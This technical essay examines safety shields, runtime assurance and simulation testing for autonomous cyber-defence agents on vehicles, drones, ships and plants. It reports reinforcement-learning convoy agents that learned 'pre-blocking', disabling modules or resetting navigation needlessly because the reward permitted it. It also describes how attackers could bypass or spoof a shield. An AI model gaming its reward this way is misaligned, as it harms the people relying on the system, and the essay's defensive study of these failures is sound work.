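If stopping the casualty vehicle needlessly does 20 units of harm and ignoring a real attack does 80, the agent should stop the vehicle when the probability of an attack is above 20/100, or 0.20. If a needless stop does 300 units of harm, perhaps because the vehicle is on exposed ground, the threshold rises to 300/380, or 0.79.

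A correct decision to stop still causes harm, because it delays the casualty just as long as a needless stop. If a stop causes 20 units of harm whether or not the attack is real, it prevents only a net 60 of the 80 units when the attack is real, and the threshold becomes 20/80, or 0.25. If it causes 300 units either way, stopping does more harm than the attack, and no probability justifies it.

L_miss in the formula must therefore be the net loss that acting would avoid, and when it is negative the agent should not act. This agrees with the draft table, which forbids stopping on exposed ground unless control is already failing, in which case the attack could cause a loss far greater than 80.

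Waiting can also help, since a few seconds of extra logging may settle the question. In *Warning and management of cyber threats by a hybrid AI system*, Faber and Paté-Cornell model an attack as a series of observable steps and use early signals to choose responses before losses occur. An agent that detects an early step has more time to collect evidence and can start with a milder response.

### What a single alert is worth

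The threshold is useful only if the agent has a realistic value for p, and a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless checks, and there is one attack in every 10,000 checks. A million checks then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 checks produce about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alert is real is

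(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. An agent that mistook the detector's 95% for the probability of an attack would act even when a false response costs 300. The correct figure is far below even the threshold of 0.20.

Catching more attacks barely helps, because even a detector that caught all of them would still raise false alarms, and the figure would rise only to 1%. For a single alert to reach a probability of 0.20, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,600, and for 0.79, to about one in 40,000.

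A second sign is often easier to get. If another detector with the same error rates also raises an alert, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to about 47%. That meets the lower threshold but not the higher one, so the draft table's requirement of two independent signs suits a 60-second block better than a drastic response.

It is hard to make the two detectors independent, though, because a loose cable or a technician's laptop could set off both. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, two alerts give a probability of only about 1.8%. An attacker who can forge one alert may also be able to forge the other.

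The rate of attacks is uncertain too, because someone has to estimate it for each mission, usually with little data. If one check in 100 coincides with an attack, as might happen close to a capable enemy, a single alert is about 49% likely to be real. Cheah and colleagues noted that even the false-alarm rates of OT detectors are often unknown. The team should therefore calculate the probability that an alert is real for a range of rates and check whether the decision changes.

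### Losses that include an injury

The figures of 20, 80 and 300 put a delayed casualty, an injured medic and a damaged vehicle on one scale. Money is a common scale, and some transport regulators already put a price on reducing the risk of death. A single scale makes comparisons simple, but it also allows enough saved equipment to outweigh an injury, even to a bystander who gains nothing from the mission.

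The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a team doesn't have to put a monetary value on each one. It can ask the people responsible for the mission how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one successful attack. If they say four, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If their answers range from two to ten, the threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.09, and their disagreement affects the decision only when the probability of an attack is between those values.

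Some injuries probably should not be traded against benefits to the mission at all. The team can set a maximum probability of injuring a bystander and apply the formula only to actions that stay below it. The rule against resetting the brake controller with anyone within 10 metres works this way. Every option, including doing nothing, may exceed the limit, so the team also has to decide in advance which option the vehicle should take in that case.

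In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (2021), Ligo, Kott and Linkov group the unintended harm that autonomous defences can do into functional, safety, security, and ethical or moral consequences. To manage the risk, they look at the agent's training, the feedback its algorithm receives and the constraints on it. In a chapter of Kott's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), they and Haley Dozier argue that a person who intervenes while the agent is working may increase the harm, so they recommend shaping the agent's behaviour beforehand.

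An agent trained by reinforcement learning can take injuries into account if its reward includes them, which the convoy agents' reward did not. But there are hardly any records of injuries caused by defending agents, so the training examples would have to come from simulation, and the agent would learn the simulation's errors. Even with a penalty for injuries in its reward, the agent may accept a small chance of hurting someone in return for frequent small gains. For rare and severe injuries, a constraint that the agent cannot trade against such gains seems safer than a penalty.

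## Building limits the agent cannot override

A constraint that the agent cannot trade away has to sit outside the agent. Ghanem places a safety shield between the learning agent and the plant. The agent proposes an action, the shield checks it against fixed rules, and the action runs only if it passes:

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, otherwise a_safe

Here b is the agent's belief, its estimate of the state of the plant and of any attack. The learned policy π turns that belief into a proposed action. The shield Σ returns 1 if the proposed action respects the plant's constraints, has the approvals it needs and can be rolled back. The fallback a_safe is a mild action that engineers chose beforehand, such as leaving the defences as they are or only increasing passive monitoring.

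Ghanem's agent also loses reward for unsafe actions during training, but this cannot replace the shield. As Ghanem writes, "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them". Suppose one reset in 1,000 injures someone, and the penalty for that is 1,000 points. The average penalty is one point per reset, so an agent that gains two points from each reset will keep resetting. A larger penalty could outweigh that gain, but it doesn't help with situations missing from the training. If no simulated medic ever stood behind the vehicle, the agent never received the penalty, whatever its size. Once training ends, the penalty has no further effect on a fixed policy.

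He wants the shield to be simpler, more transparent and more conservative than the policy, so that engineers can verify it separately. In his equation, however, the shield evaluates the proposal using b, the same belief the agent used to choose it, so false data could mislead both.

### Taking unsafe actions off the menu

Ghanem's shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes this arrangement and another in which the shield acts before the agent chooses. At every step, the shield removes the actions that would break the safety rule, and the agent picks from the rest. This is called action masking. On the casualty vehicle, the agent could not choose "reset the brake controller" while the vehicle was moving.

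Masking can start during training, so that the agent learns to stop first and then reset. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that builds the mask automatically from a model of the environment. The tool computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a yes-or-no mask at each training step. In one demonstration, the agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava, and the permitted risk, set at either 0.01 or 0.001, determines how far from the lava it has to stay.

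Those risk estimates are only as accurate as the model. A team can model a small grid exactly, but nobody has an exact model of a truck with an intruder in its network. For a truck, the team would probably write most of the mask by hand from its hazard analysis.

A mask can also go out of date before the command arrives, so the shield has to check again just before execution. A language-model agent that writes its own commands has no complete list of commands to mask, so the shield can only use the check before execution.

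### A simple controller in reserve

Sometimes rejecting a command is not enough, and another controller has to take over. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when the system gets close to an unsafe region. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors. The general name for such designs is runtime assurance.

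*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the US Air Force. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

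The complex controller in that case was a person, and the rescue system needed no model of how he flew. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a mechanism doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. This suits a defending agent, which a team may retrain every time attackers change their methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned component proposes actions but can control the machine only under certain conditions.

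The monitor has to switch early enough. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule yet, but no controller can save it. A state counts as safe only if the backup controller can still prevent the accident from there. For a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with braking deceleration a, the speed v must satisfy

v ≤ √(2 × a × d)

If the casualty vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 km/h. It can stop within 5 metres only from about 20 km/h or less. While the brake controller restarts, its deceleration is roughly zero, so the highest safe speed is zero, however far away the obstacle is.

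Simplex makes a system more cautious, because the complex controller may operate only where the simple one can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this caution in mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. They also note that when a filter adjusts each command instead of switching controllers, its corrections can make the system chatter.

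Bansal and colleagues worked on a car whose safety layer could respond only with a full stop. In their version, the safety layer first reports the broken constraint to the complex layer, which then sends a second proposal. The safety layer overrides the complex layer only if that proposal also fails. A cyber agent could use the same feedback. If the shield rejects a reset with the reason "vehicle moving", the agent can propose a stop first.

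The proof that the chosen action is always safe rests on three assumptions. First, the check must never pass an unsafe action. Second, the vehicle must start in a state where some safe action exists, and that action must lead to another such state. Third, the safety software must operate in the conditions its designers assumed. Engineers can work on the first assumption in the laboratory, but an attacker can make the third false.

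### One rule on the casualty vehicle

The draft rules for the casualty vehicle forbid resetting the brake controller while the vehicle is moving. They have the gateway computer check the conditions for a reset, but the agent runs on the same computer, so an intruder there could control both the agent and the check. It would be safer to run the check on a small separate computer that has the only connection to the brake controller's reset input.

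The shield should not share software with the agent either. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in mission-critical engineering, cites experience from nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program share the same faults and the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the agent would therefore make a poor shield.

With illustrative numbers, the rule could work as follows:

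1. The agent requests the reset, attaching the time and the operator's approval.
2. The shield discards the request if it is more than half a second old.
3. The shield reads the speed. It treats a missing reading, or one more than 0.1 seconds old, as movement.
4. The speed must stay below 0.1 metres per second for two full seconds, so that a brief pause does not count as a stop.
5. If the speed test fails, the shield refuses, sends the reason to the agent and increases logging. The brake controller keeps running.
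6. If the test succeeds, the shield locks the parking brake on and triggers the reset. It releases the lock only after the brakes pass their own test.

Speed is one of the easier conditions to check. The draft also requires that nobody be within 10 metres, which is harder. Bansal and colleagues use a laser-based detector that is certain to find an obstacle only if its height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detector could therefore miss a soldier lying on the ground, and the shield would treat the area as clear. A medic's confirmation that nobody is within 10 metres would be better evidence.

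### When the speed reading is false

If an attacker sends a false speed of zero while the vehicle is travelling at 25 km/h, the request passes the speed test. The shield, following its rule exactly, then applies a parking brake meant to hold a stationary vehicle and restarts the controller that might have prevented a skid.

Zheng and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, in which the reasoning is formally correct but the model of the world is wrong. As with the operating domain, the remedy is a speed sensor with its own wiring, in this case connected directly to the shield. A wheel sensor would work in most conditions, but it reads zero when locked wheels slide through mud, so a radar pointed at the ground would be a good second sensor.

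The wired sensor readings alone should determine whether the reset can proceed, and a disagreement with the network reading should raise an alarm. If the network reading also had to agree, the attacker could block the reset indefinitely by faking movement, even when the brake controller is infected and needs restarting.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested how false position readings affect a drone's safety filter. The drone had to stay inside a square, and an ordinary safety filter changed any command that would take it out. In simulation, the filter kept the drone inside despite random noise and a small constant error in the position reading. When the researchers froze the reading or scaled it down, the drone left the square with the filter still running. In real flights, a constant error of 1.5 metres also caused the drone to leave the square.

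The improved filter is designed to tolerate one false measurement, whichever sensor it comes from. It receives eight measurements, two copies each of two position and two velocity values. It leaves out each measurement in turn and calculates where the drone could be from the other seven. It then considers only commands that are safe for every plausible position and picks the one closest to the intended command. If no command is safe for all of them, the filter orders the drone to stop moving. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there, both in simulation and in real flight.

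The real flights were an easier test than they sound, because the second set of readings was a copy of the first, with false values added in software. Two real instruments would disagree slightly even without an attack. The guarantee also fails if the attacker falsifies two measurements at once, which is plausible when both travel over the same network.

Comparing sensors doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite positions across a group of drones. In simulation, the position error grew slowly, reaching 3.6 metres after 400 seconds. When some of the drones had an independent absolute position reference, the recovery method kept their error to about 0.45 metres. The drones without one kept their error to about 0.56 metres by measuring their distance to the others.

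### An attack on the safety layer

According to the FBI, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. The controllers belonged to the plant's safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down in an emergency. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an attempt to disable the system by reprogramming its controllers. The new code failed a validation check, and the system shut the plant down safely. The US government attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute.

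The plant was partly lucky, because bugs in the malware caused the anomaly that the controllers detected, according to an FBI finding quoted in Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. Without those bugs, the attackers might have left the plant running with no working emergency shutdown. The safety system was not isolated, and they had reached it from the office network through the control network.

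A shield is an equally attractive target, and attackers could reach it through the agent it supervises. The agent should therefore be unable to change the shield or the safety system, even to repair them. In Ghanem's simulated factory, the safety functions are hardwired and outside the agent's reach. On the casualty vehicle, changing the shield's rules could require a cable and a physical key. Repairs would be slower because a technician would have to come to the vehicle, but an attacker who took over the agent would gain no control of the shield. An agent authorised to carry out attacks should not interact with live safety controllers at all, because even Triton's failed attempt stopped a plant.

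An attacker can also try to go around the shield. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who controls a drone's ground station and network software and could send commands straight to the autopilot, bypassing any monitor. They separated the network software from the monitor and autopilot using seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs apart. In simulation, the average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with one autopilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 with another. Isolation caused most of the increase, and the checks added very little. Memory use rose by about half with one autopilot and more than doubled with the other. They found that the drone was still controllable, though they did not test a physical one.

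### Why there is no single safe state

Ghanem's fallback of leaving the defences alone works for a factory whose process is under control. For vehicles, the right fallback depends on the type of vehicle and its situation. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can come to rest, a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low, provided its position readings are accurate. The casualty vehicle can stop on a quiet track, but under fire it should probably keep driving to cover, even with a suspect navigation unit.

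The single a_safe in the shield's equation should therefore become a_safe(x), where x is the physical situation. The team would prepare a short list of safe actions for each vehicle, such as "drive to cover", "follow the track back slowly" and "stop", with the conditions for using each. The choice must rely on data the attacker cannot easily alter, as the speed check does.

Finner and colleagues deal with the same tension in ship systems that repair themselves. They propose six design principles:

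- *Mission and risk awareness.* The system measures its own health against limits that the owner can adjust.
- *Risk-adaptive functionality.* It can isolate or switch off functions as its health declines, and it starts a replacement first if the function has to continue.
- *Nested defence.* Components, whole systems and groups of systems each need protection, because secure parts do not guarantee a secure whole.
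- *Periodically secure.* The system regularly returns to a state that its vendor has declared secure.
- *Proportional response.* The response matches the risk to the mission, since overreacting and failing to act can both do damage.
- *As autonomous as possible.* The degree of autonomy fits the owner's appetite for risk, and may start low and grow with the system's abilities.

Restarting regularly from clean software can conflict with responding in proportion, because a restart may come at the worst moment. Finner and colleagues compare this to an antelope whose body puts off fighting an infection until the animal has escaped a lion. A vehicle under fire could likewise put off resetting its navigation until it reaches cover. Finner and colleagues drew the principles from building prototypes and do not report how well a system that follows them withstands attacks.

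### Recovering drones with false sensors

Drones are a hard case because they have to keep flying while their software determines which sensors are reliable. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano et al., 2025) describes a recovery controller based on Simplex. In its example, false GPS signals make a drone appear higher than it is, so it descends towards the ground. The system detects that the reported altitude does not fit its commands. The recovery controller then estimates the altitude from a physics-based model of the drone and makes the drone climb back.

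That controller needs safe destinations chosen before the mission, but a landing site that was empty during planning may be crowded later. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model pick a site from the camera image and a separate verifier check that the site is safe and reachable. They had no test results at the time. The verifier would be the only check on an invented landing site. *SpecGuard* (2024) adds that a recovery must also respect the mission's limits on area, altitude and speed, so that a drone does not avoid a crash by flying into a busy flight path.

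In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how well a learned controller flies a drone when attacks falsify its sensor readings. They trained the system in two stages. First, a "teacher" network received the sensor readings along with accurate information about each attack, and the controller learned to fly using the teacher's summary of the drone's state. A "student" network then learned to produce nearly the same summary from the last 200 sets of sensor readings alone, and it replaces the teacher in flight.

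The evaluation compared ARMOR with an earlier recovery controller that switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabiliser. A mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal.

| False sensor | Earlier controller: success | Earlier controller: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40% | 50% | 87% | 0% |
| Gyroscope (rotation) | 32% | 60% | 83% | 0% |
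| Accelerometer | 30% | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| Magnetometer (heading) | 62% | 15% | 94% | 0% |
| Optical flow (movement over ground) | 46% | 30% | 90% | 0% |

A third controller, trained against a simulated adversary, came close to ARMOR on these attacks, averaging 83% success with no crashes. The difference was much larger on unfamiliar attacks. After training only on false GPS data, ARMOR completed 60% of missions with false gyroscope data and never crashed, while the adversarially trained controller completed none and crashed in 60%. When the gyroscope and accelerometer data were both false, ARMOR completed 50% of missions and crashed in 10%.

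These results come from one simulated drone, and the attacker could not tamper with the onboard software, which is the kind of attack a defending agent has to worry about. ARMOR is a neural network without a safety proof, so it cannot serve as the verified controller in a Simplex design. It could replace the complex controller and reduce how often the simple, verified one has to take over.

### Harm that passes every check

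A shield that checks actions one at a time can approve a harmful series. Amorim and colleagues describe an autopilot that checks each control setting against its own limits, although some combinations of permitted values make the drone crash. Another autopilot accepted a command to open the parachute while the drone was climbing. Their monitor checks settings against each other and commands against the state of the drone, and it detected all three types of attack they had written rules for. But a fixed rule can also block an action that would prevent harm. In their example, the monitor would stop a skilled pilot from opening the parachute outside the normal conditions to avoid a head-on collision.

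On the casualty vehicle, the agent may block a message source for 60 seconds. If it repeats the block every minute, the block becomes permanent without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the shield needs a record of past blocks so that it can enforce a limit, such as three per source per hour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the shield its own state, which can hold this record and also enforce an order of actions, such as blocking the false source before resetting navigation. The shield still covers only the sequences that someone thought of. Slow deception is harder to catch. Dash and colleagues note that false GPS data can move a drone off course in small steps, each of which looks safe.

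A shield cannot help when the agent fails to act, because the shield has no proposal to check. A monitor that tracked the aircraft's height and path saved the F-16 pilot, who had given no forbidden command. The casualty vehicle needs a similar monitor, with its own sensors and a simple controller that can choose among the prepared safe states. If the vehicle strays more than, say, five metres from its route and the agent has not responded within two seconds, the simple controller takes over. The team would have to tune those limits carefully, since a detour around a crater also takes the vehicle off its route.

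## Testing defending agents in simulation

Tuning a defending agent's limits takes thousands of runs, some of which end in a crash, so teams start with a simulated vehicle. A simulator can also repeat the same mission with and without the agent, which is impossible on a real road. Its results are limited by the quality of the attacks, alerts and scoring that the team builds in, and published tests tend to be weak on at least one of these.

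### Four runs of the same mission

During the ARCD programme, QinetiQ developed Dstl's blueprint for testing defending agents. The public summary mentions six phases without naming them. It describes a repeating cycle in which evaluators identify the main risks, gather evidence to reduce their uncertainty, and report updated estimates so that developers can improve the agent.

QinetiQ tried the blueprint on agents that other companies had trained to defend a simulated military communication network. The agents trained in PrimAITE, a simulator that QinetiQ (2024) has released for outside developers to use and extend. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, which Frazer-Nash describes as a full virtualised cyber range, a network of virtual machines on which teams can run attacks safely. The move exposed configuration mismatches between the two environments. Such mismatches contribute to the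 simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and on the real system.

Cyber simulators usually score a defender by how many computers the attacker compromises. QinetiQ instead used mission success criteria, which measure how well the agent lets the network's users meet their objectives. An agent that removed all the malware would still score badly if it cut off messages that a commander needed.

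These criteria tell testers most when they compare four versions of the same mission. The figures below are invented for the casualty vehicle.

| Version of the mission | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 98% |
| Attack alone | 40% |
| Attack with defence | 85% |
| Defence with no attack | 90% |

During an attack, the agent raises the share of completed missions from 40% to 85%. When there is no attack, it lowers the share from 98% to 90% because it sometimes stops the vehicle or isolates a module unnecessarily.

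Whether the agent is worth having therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of missions comes under attack, the agent raises overall success only when

p × 45 > (1 − p) × 8

so p must be above 8/53, or about 15%. If attacks are rarer than that, the army completes more missions with the agent switched off. A test that always includes an attack would show the gain of 45 points and miss the loss of 8. Testers should make the same four comparisons for injuries, since an agent could save missions and still hurt more people.

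### What an agent does when nothing is wrong

Cheah and colleagues compared their convoy agents with a control run with all the defences switched off. They report no score for a run without an attack, but the learned behaviours they list suggest that the agents would have taken defensive actions in one. One agent disconnects the vehicle's media module even when the detector reports nothing, and another resets the navigation unit whatever input it receives.

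Resetting the navigation unit works well in the simulation. If the attack comes from the media module, the agent has already cut the module off, and the reset clears any false position. On a real truck, though, the unit needs time to find its position after a reset. The trained system makes ten decisions a second, so an agent that always chose to reset could keep the truck from ever finding its position.

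All the agents soon learned what Cheah and colleagues call "pre-blocking", which means disabling a module or its connections at the start of a run, before the attacker can act. The reward included no penalty for a disabled module, so this was a sensible way to earn it. Cheah and colleagues accepted pre-blocking as a valid policy, but it left the other agents with nothing to learn. The researchers therefore improved the training data and gave the agents more information, such as which modules were already isolated. The habit of disconnecting the media module looks like a remnant of pre-blocking.

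### What counts as a win

The convoy's reward doesn't count injuries, so a truck that hits a pedestrian but delivers its cargo on time scores higher than one that brakes for the pedestrian and arrives late. A fatal collision that ends the journey receives a reward of 0, the same as a breakdown. The score for each run is the highest reward in any single step, so events in other steps can't lower it.

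A study of a ship's control system has a different problem with its scoring. Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, trained two cooperating agents to protect the system that monitors and controls a ship's machinery. Their simulator models the network around the propulsion and the chilled water plants. On most components, an agent can do one of four things:

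- *contain* the component, which stops the infection spreading but takes the component out of service;
- *eradicate* the infection;
- *recover* the component, which returns it to service;
- *wait*.

None of these actions slows or steers the ship. A follow-up in the same simulator, *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), uses the same four actions.

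The agents win if, within 50 steps, no component is infected or contained. They lose if the infection reaches critical equipment. Any other result is a draw. Wilson and colleagues varied the probability that an infection raises an alert, and report that the agents won over 97.5% of episodes when 75% of alerts were visible.

The published average doesn't quite support that figure. It is 0.977, on a scale where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If W is the share of wins and D the share of draws, then

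W + D/2 = 0.977

The agents could have won 97.7% of episodes and lost the rest, or won 95.4% and drawn the rest, so the average shows only that they won over 95%. A win rate above 97.5% would mean that they lost about 2% of episodes, with the attacker reaching the propulsion or cooling equipment. Winning 95.4% with no losses would be safer, so a test report should give wins, draws and losses separately.

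A draw can also be harmful. Even with no alerts, the agents drew almost every episode. They could hold off an infection by keeping components out of service, but in a narrow channel that might run the ship aground. The simulator doesn't model a channel, and it counts a win regardless of what the ship lost.

### Where the alerts come from

In the ship simulator, only real or attempted infections trigger alerts, so the agents never face a false alarm, though they may miss an attack. Detection in the convoy is simplified even further, because the program that plays the attacker also sends the detection messages. Cheah and colleagues varied the delay before detection but did not build an actual detector.

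When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, and an agent that has only received true alerts has not learned to discount false ones. It would probably treat a technician's laptop as an intruder if an alert flagged it. The ship results also depend heavily on the detector, with the average score falling from nearly 1 when every alert is visible to 0.79 when half are and 0.55 when a quarter are. Testers should also measure how the score changes as false alarms increase.

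Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, gave the defending agent more realistic information. They built an emulated plant in which working control software ran two simulated water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the controllers. The defending agent can reset one of three supervisory computers, one tank's process, or everything. It sees only counts of the messages passing between parts of the network, including messages from normal work, and never learns directly what the attacker has done.

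To learn what those counts look like during an attack, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds each, or about 14 days. A full model would have needed roughly 100 million measurements, about 2,000 for each of the 52,500 combinations of possible plant state and agent action. Le and Stadler therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment.

That assumption leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions. A reset gives a machine a new network address, and other machines have to reconnect to it, which presumably changes the traffic. An agent trained without those changes could mistake the effects of its own reset for another attack.

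### Attackers that follow a script

Le and Stadler used the same three attackers in training and in the final evaluation, which ran 20 episodes against each on the emulated plant. One attacker heads for the tanks by the shortest path, one explores the network first, and one avoids machines that the defender has recently reset.

The best agent came close to the performance of an idealised one that always knew the true state of the plant. It keeps 500 guesses about that state and updates them after every period. The update approximates this rule:

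new belief in s ∝ P(measurement | s) × Σ P(s | s′, defender's action) × old belief in s′

Here s is a possible current state, s′ is a possible previous one, and the sum runs over every s′. The term P(s | s′, defender's action) is the probability that the plant moves from s′ to s in one period, given the defender's action. In Le and Stadler's model, this probability depends on the attacker's next move, so the agent has to know the attacker's strategy, which no real defender knows. Two other agents worked directly from the latest one or four measurements, without using these probabilities. Their costs were higher and more variable.

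Another useful test would be to give the agent the wrong model of its attacker. An agent that expects an intruder to explore first may react too late to one who goes straight for the tanks.

One good reason to use scripted attackers is Cheah and colleagues' worry that an attacker and a defender that both learn might become good only at beating each other. But *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which reports a workshop of 25 specialists, warns that simplistic or predictable attackers produce brittle defenders. A team can address both problems by training the defender against some attackers and testing it against others, including some that people control.

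In Ghanem's factory simulation, the share of attacks reaching the physical process fell from 24.7% in an unimproved factory to 3.3% with the learning agent. This looks like the most impressive result among these studies, but most of the drop did not require learning. Closer monitoring of the remote gateway and the engineering workstation, with no adaptation, cut the share to 13.1%, and simple threshold rules cut it to 7.1%. Learning accounts for only the last 3.8 points, though it also produced half as many false alarms as the threshold rules.

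The agent detected attacks after an average of 51 minutes, compared with 196 for the unimproved factory, and contained them after 90 minutes instead of 310. These averages cover only the episodes in which the defence detected or contained an attack. A defence that missed the hardest attacks could therefore look faster than one that caught them late.

Every episode followed the same kind of campaign, from a phishing message and a stolen password to an attempted change in a PLC. The agent began to outperform the other strategies between the password theft and the unusual remote session, when it started to combine weak signs. An attacker who got in through a contractor's laptop would not produce those signs, so the 3.3% may not apply to that kind of attack.

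### No study counted injuries

The table compares what the four studies measured.

| Study | Success means | Attacker | Information for the agent | Physical outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy (Cheah and colleagues) | Trucks arrive on time with their cargo | Scripted, with varied source and timing | Alerts from the attacker's own program | Position, arrival and cargo |
| Ship (Wilson and colleagues) | All components clean and in service within 50 steps | Programmed to spread through the network | True alerts, some of them missing | None beyond infection of critical equipment |
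| Water tanks (Le and Stadler) | Low total cost of intrusion and resets | Three fixed strategies, also used in training | Measured message counts | Whether the attacker has corrupted a tank's process |
| Factory (Ghanem) | Attack stopped before it reaches the process | One type of campaign | Alerts from data assumed to be reliable | Whether the attack reached the process |

None of these studies measured an injury, a collision or damaged equipment. The convoy study comes closest to a physical result because it follows the trucks to their destination. The factory study recommends counting violations of safety constraints and delays to critical messages, but its results include neither figure. The shield kept Ghanem's agent from taking certain actions, but the results do not show how often the agent proposed them.

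Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety. Their agent receives a penalty of 10 for each period in which an attacker has corrupted a tank's process, whether the level is slightly wrong or the tank is overflowing. Resetting one process carries a penalty of 3, whatever the state of the tank. Resetting everything carries a penalty of 12, which is more than the penalty for one period with a corrupted tank. These penalties may suit a pair of storage tanks, but using them for a tank that cools a reactor would be reckless.

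### Harm between two time steps

Some harm goes uncounted because of how simulators handle time. In each step, a typical simulator lets the attacker act, then the defender, and then calculates the score. If the attacker compromises a computer and the defender cleans it within the same step, the score is the same as if nothing had happened.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, correct this by counting compromised computers both during the step and at its end, and taking the larger number:

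true score = max(during, end)

If three computers are compromised during a step but only two are still compromised at its end, the true score is 3, while the usual score is 2. Bates and colleagues studied office-style networks, but the problem is worse for machinery. In Le and Stadler's model, a reset that coincides with an attempt to tamper with a tank cancels the attempt completely. On a real plant, the attacker might have held a valve open for most of those 30 seconds. A pump can burst a pipe in that time, and resetting the controller will not repair the pipe.

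A simulator for machinery should therefore keep the physical process running between the agent's decisions and record the extremes, such as the highest pressure or the shortest distance to a person. If the agent makes one decision a second, the casualty vehicle can travel 7 metres between decisions.

Averages can also hide harm. Bates and colleagues trained agents 25 times for each setup, tested them over 1,000 episodes, and reported the average of the worst 5% as well as the overall average. For the casualty vehicle, the worst 5% might be missions in which the agent stopped the vehicle on exposed ground. Even so, an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes will probably not occur in a test of 1,000.

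The comparison of rewards also matters for safety. The agents that did best on average gained a point when no computer was compromised and lost one when all were. More elaborate rewards, with a separate penalty for each action and each compromised computer, produced worse agents and less stable training. The worst agents received only the penalty for losing the whole network. An agent whose only safety signal is a penalty for a rare injury would probably learn just as badly. It would need feedback on more frequent events that lead up to injuries, such as moving while someone is close by.

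### Measuring lost services

Mission success is a good final measure, but it doesn't explain what went wrong along the way. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, measure how much an attack disrupts important services over a period:

loss = Σ_i w_i × Σ_j n_j × cost(i, j)

Here n_j is the number of time steps in which the attacker disrupts service j, and cost(i, j) is how much each of those steps harms goal i. The weights w_i show how much each goal matters and add up to 1. Calculating the loss for successive periods shows whether the system is recovering or getting worse.

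Cadet and colleagues apply the formula to a payroll system, with confidentiality, integrity and availability as the goals. For the casualty vehicle, the goals might be safety, with a weight of 0.7, and delivery, with a weight of 0.3. Suppose each second without brakes causes a loss of 10 for safety and 2 for delivery, while each second without navigation causes a loss of 1 for safety and 5 for delivery. Three seconds without brakes then gives a weighted loss of 3 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2), or 22.8. Twenty seconds without navigation gives 20 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5), or 44.

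So the formula scores a nuisance as almost twice as bad as a failure that could kill someone. Raising the penalty for losing the brakes would fix this example, but a long enough nuisance would still score worse. Each service needs its own limit on how long any single loss can last, based on how long the machine can safely go without it.

The formula also counts only disruption caused by the attacker. If the defending agent resets the brake controller, the vehicle loses its brakes but n_j does not change. For a test of the agent, n_j should count every second without the service, whoever caused the outage. The measure would then also work in a run with no attack.

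### Networks the agent has not seen

An agent can also do well by learning the peculiarities of its simulator. Suppose the simulated network always sends an attack alert two steps before the attacker moves. The agent may learn to wait for the second step, and on a real network the attacker will be gone by then. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* calls such peculiarities simulator artefacts and describes them as a significant risk in simple simulators.

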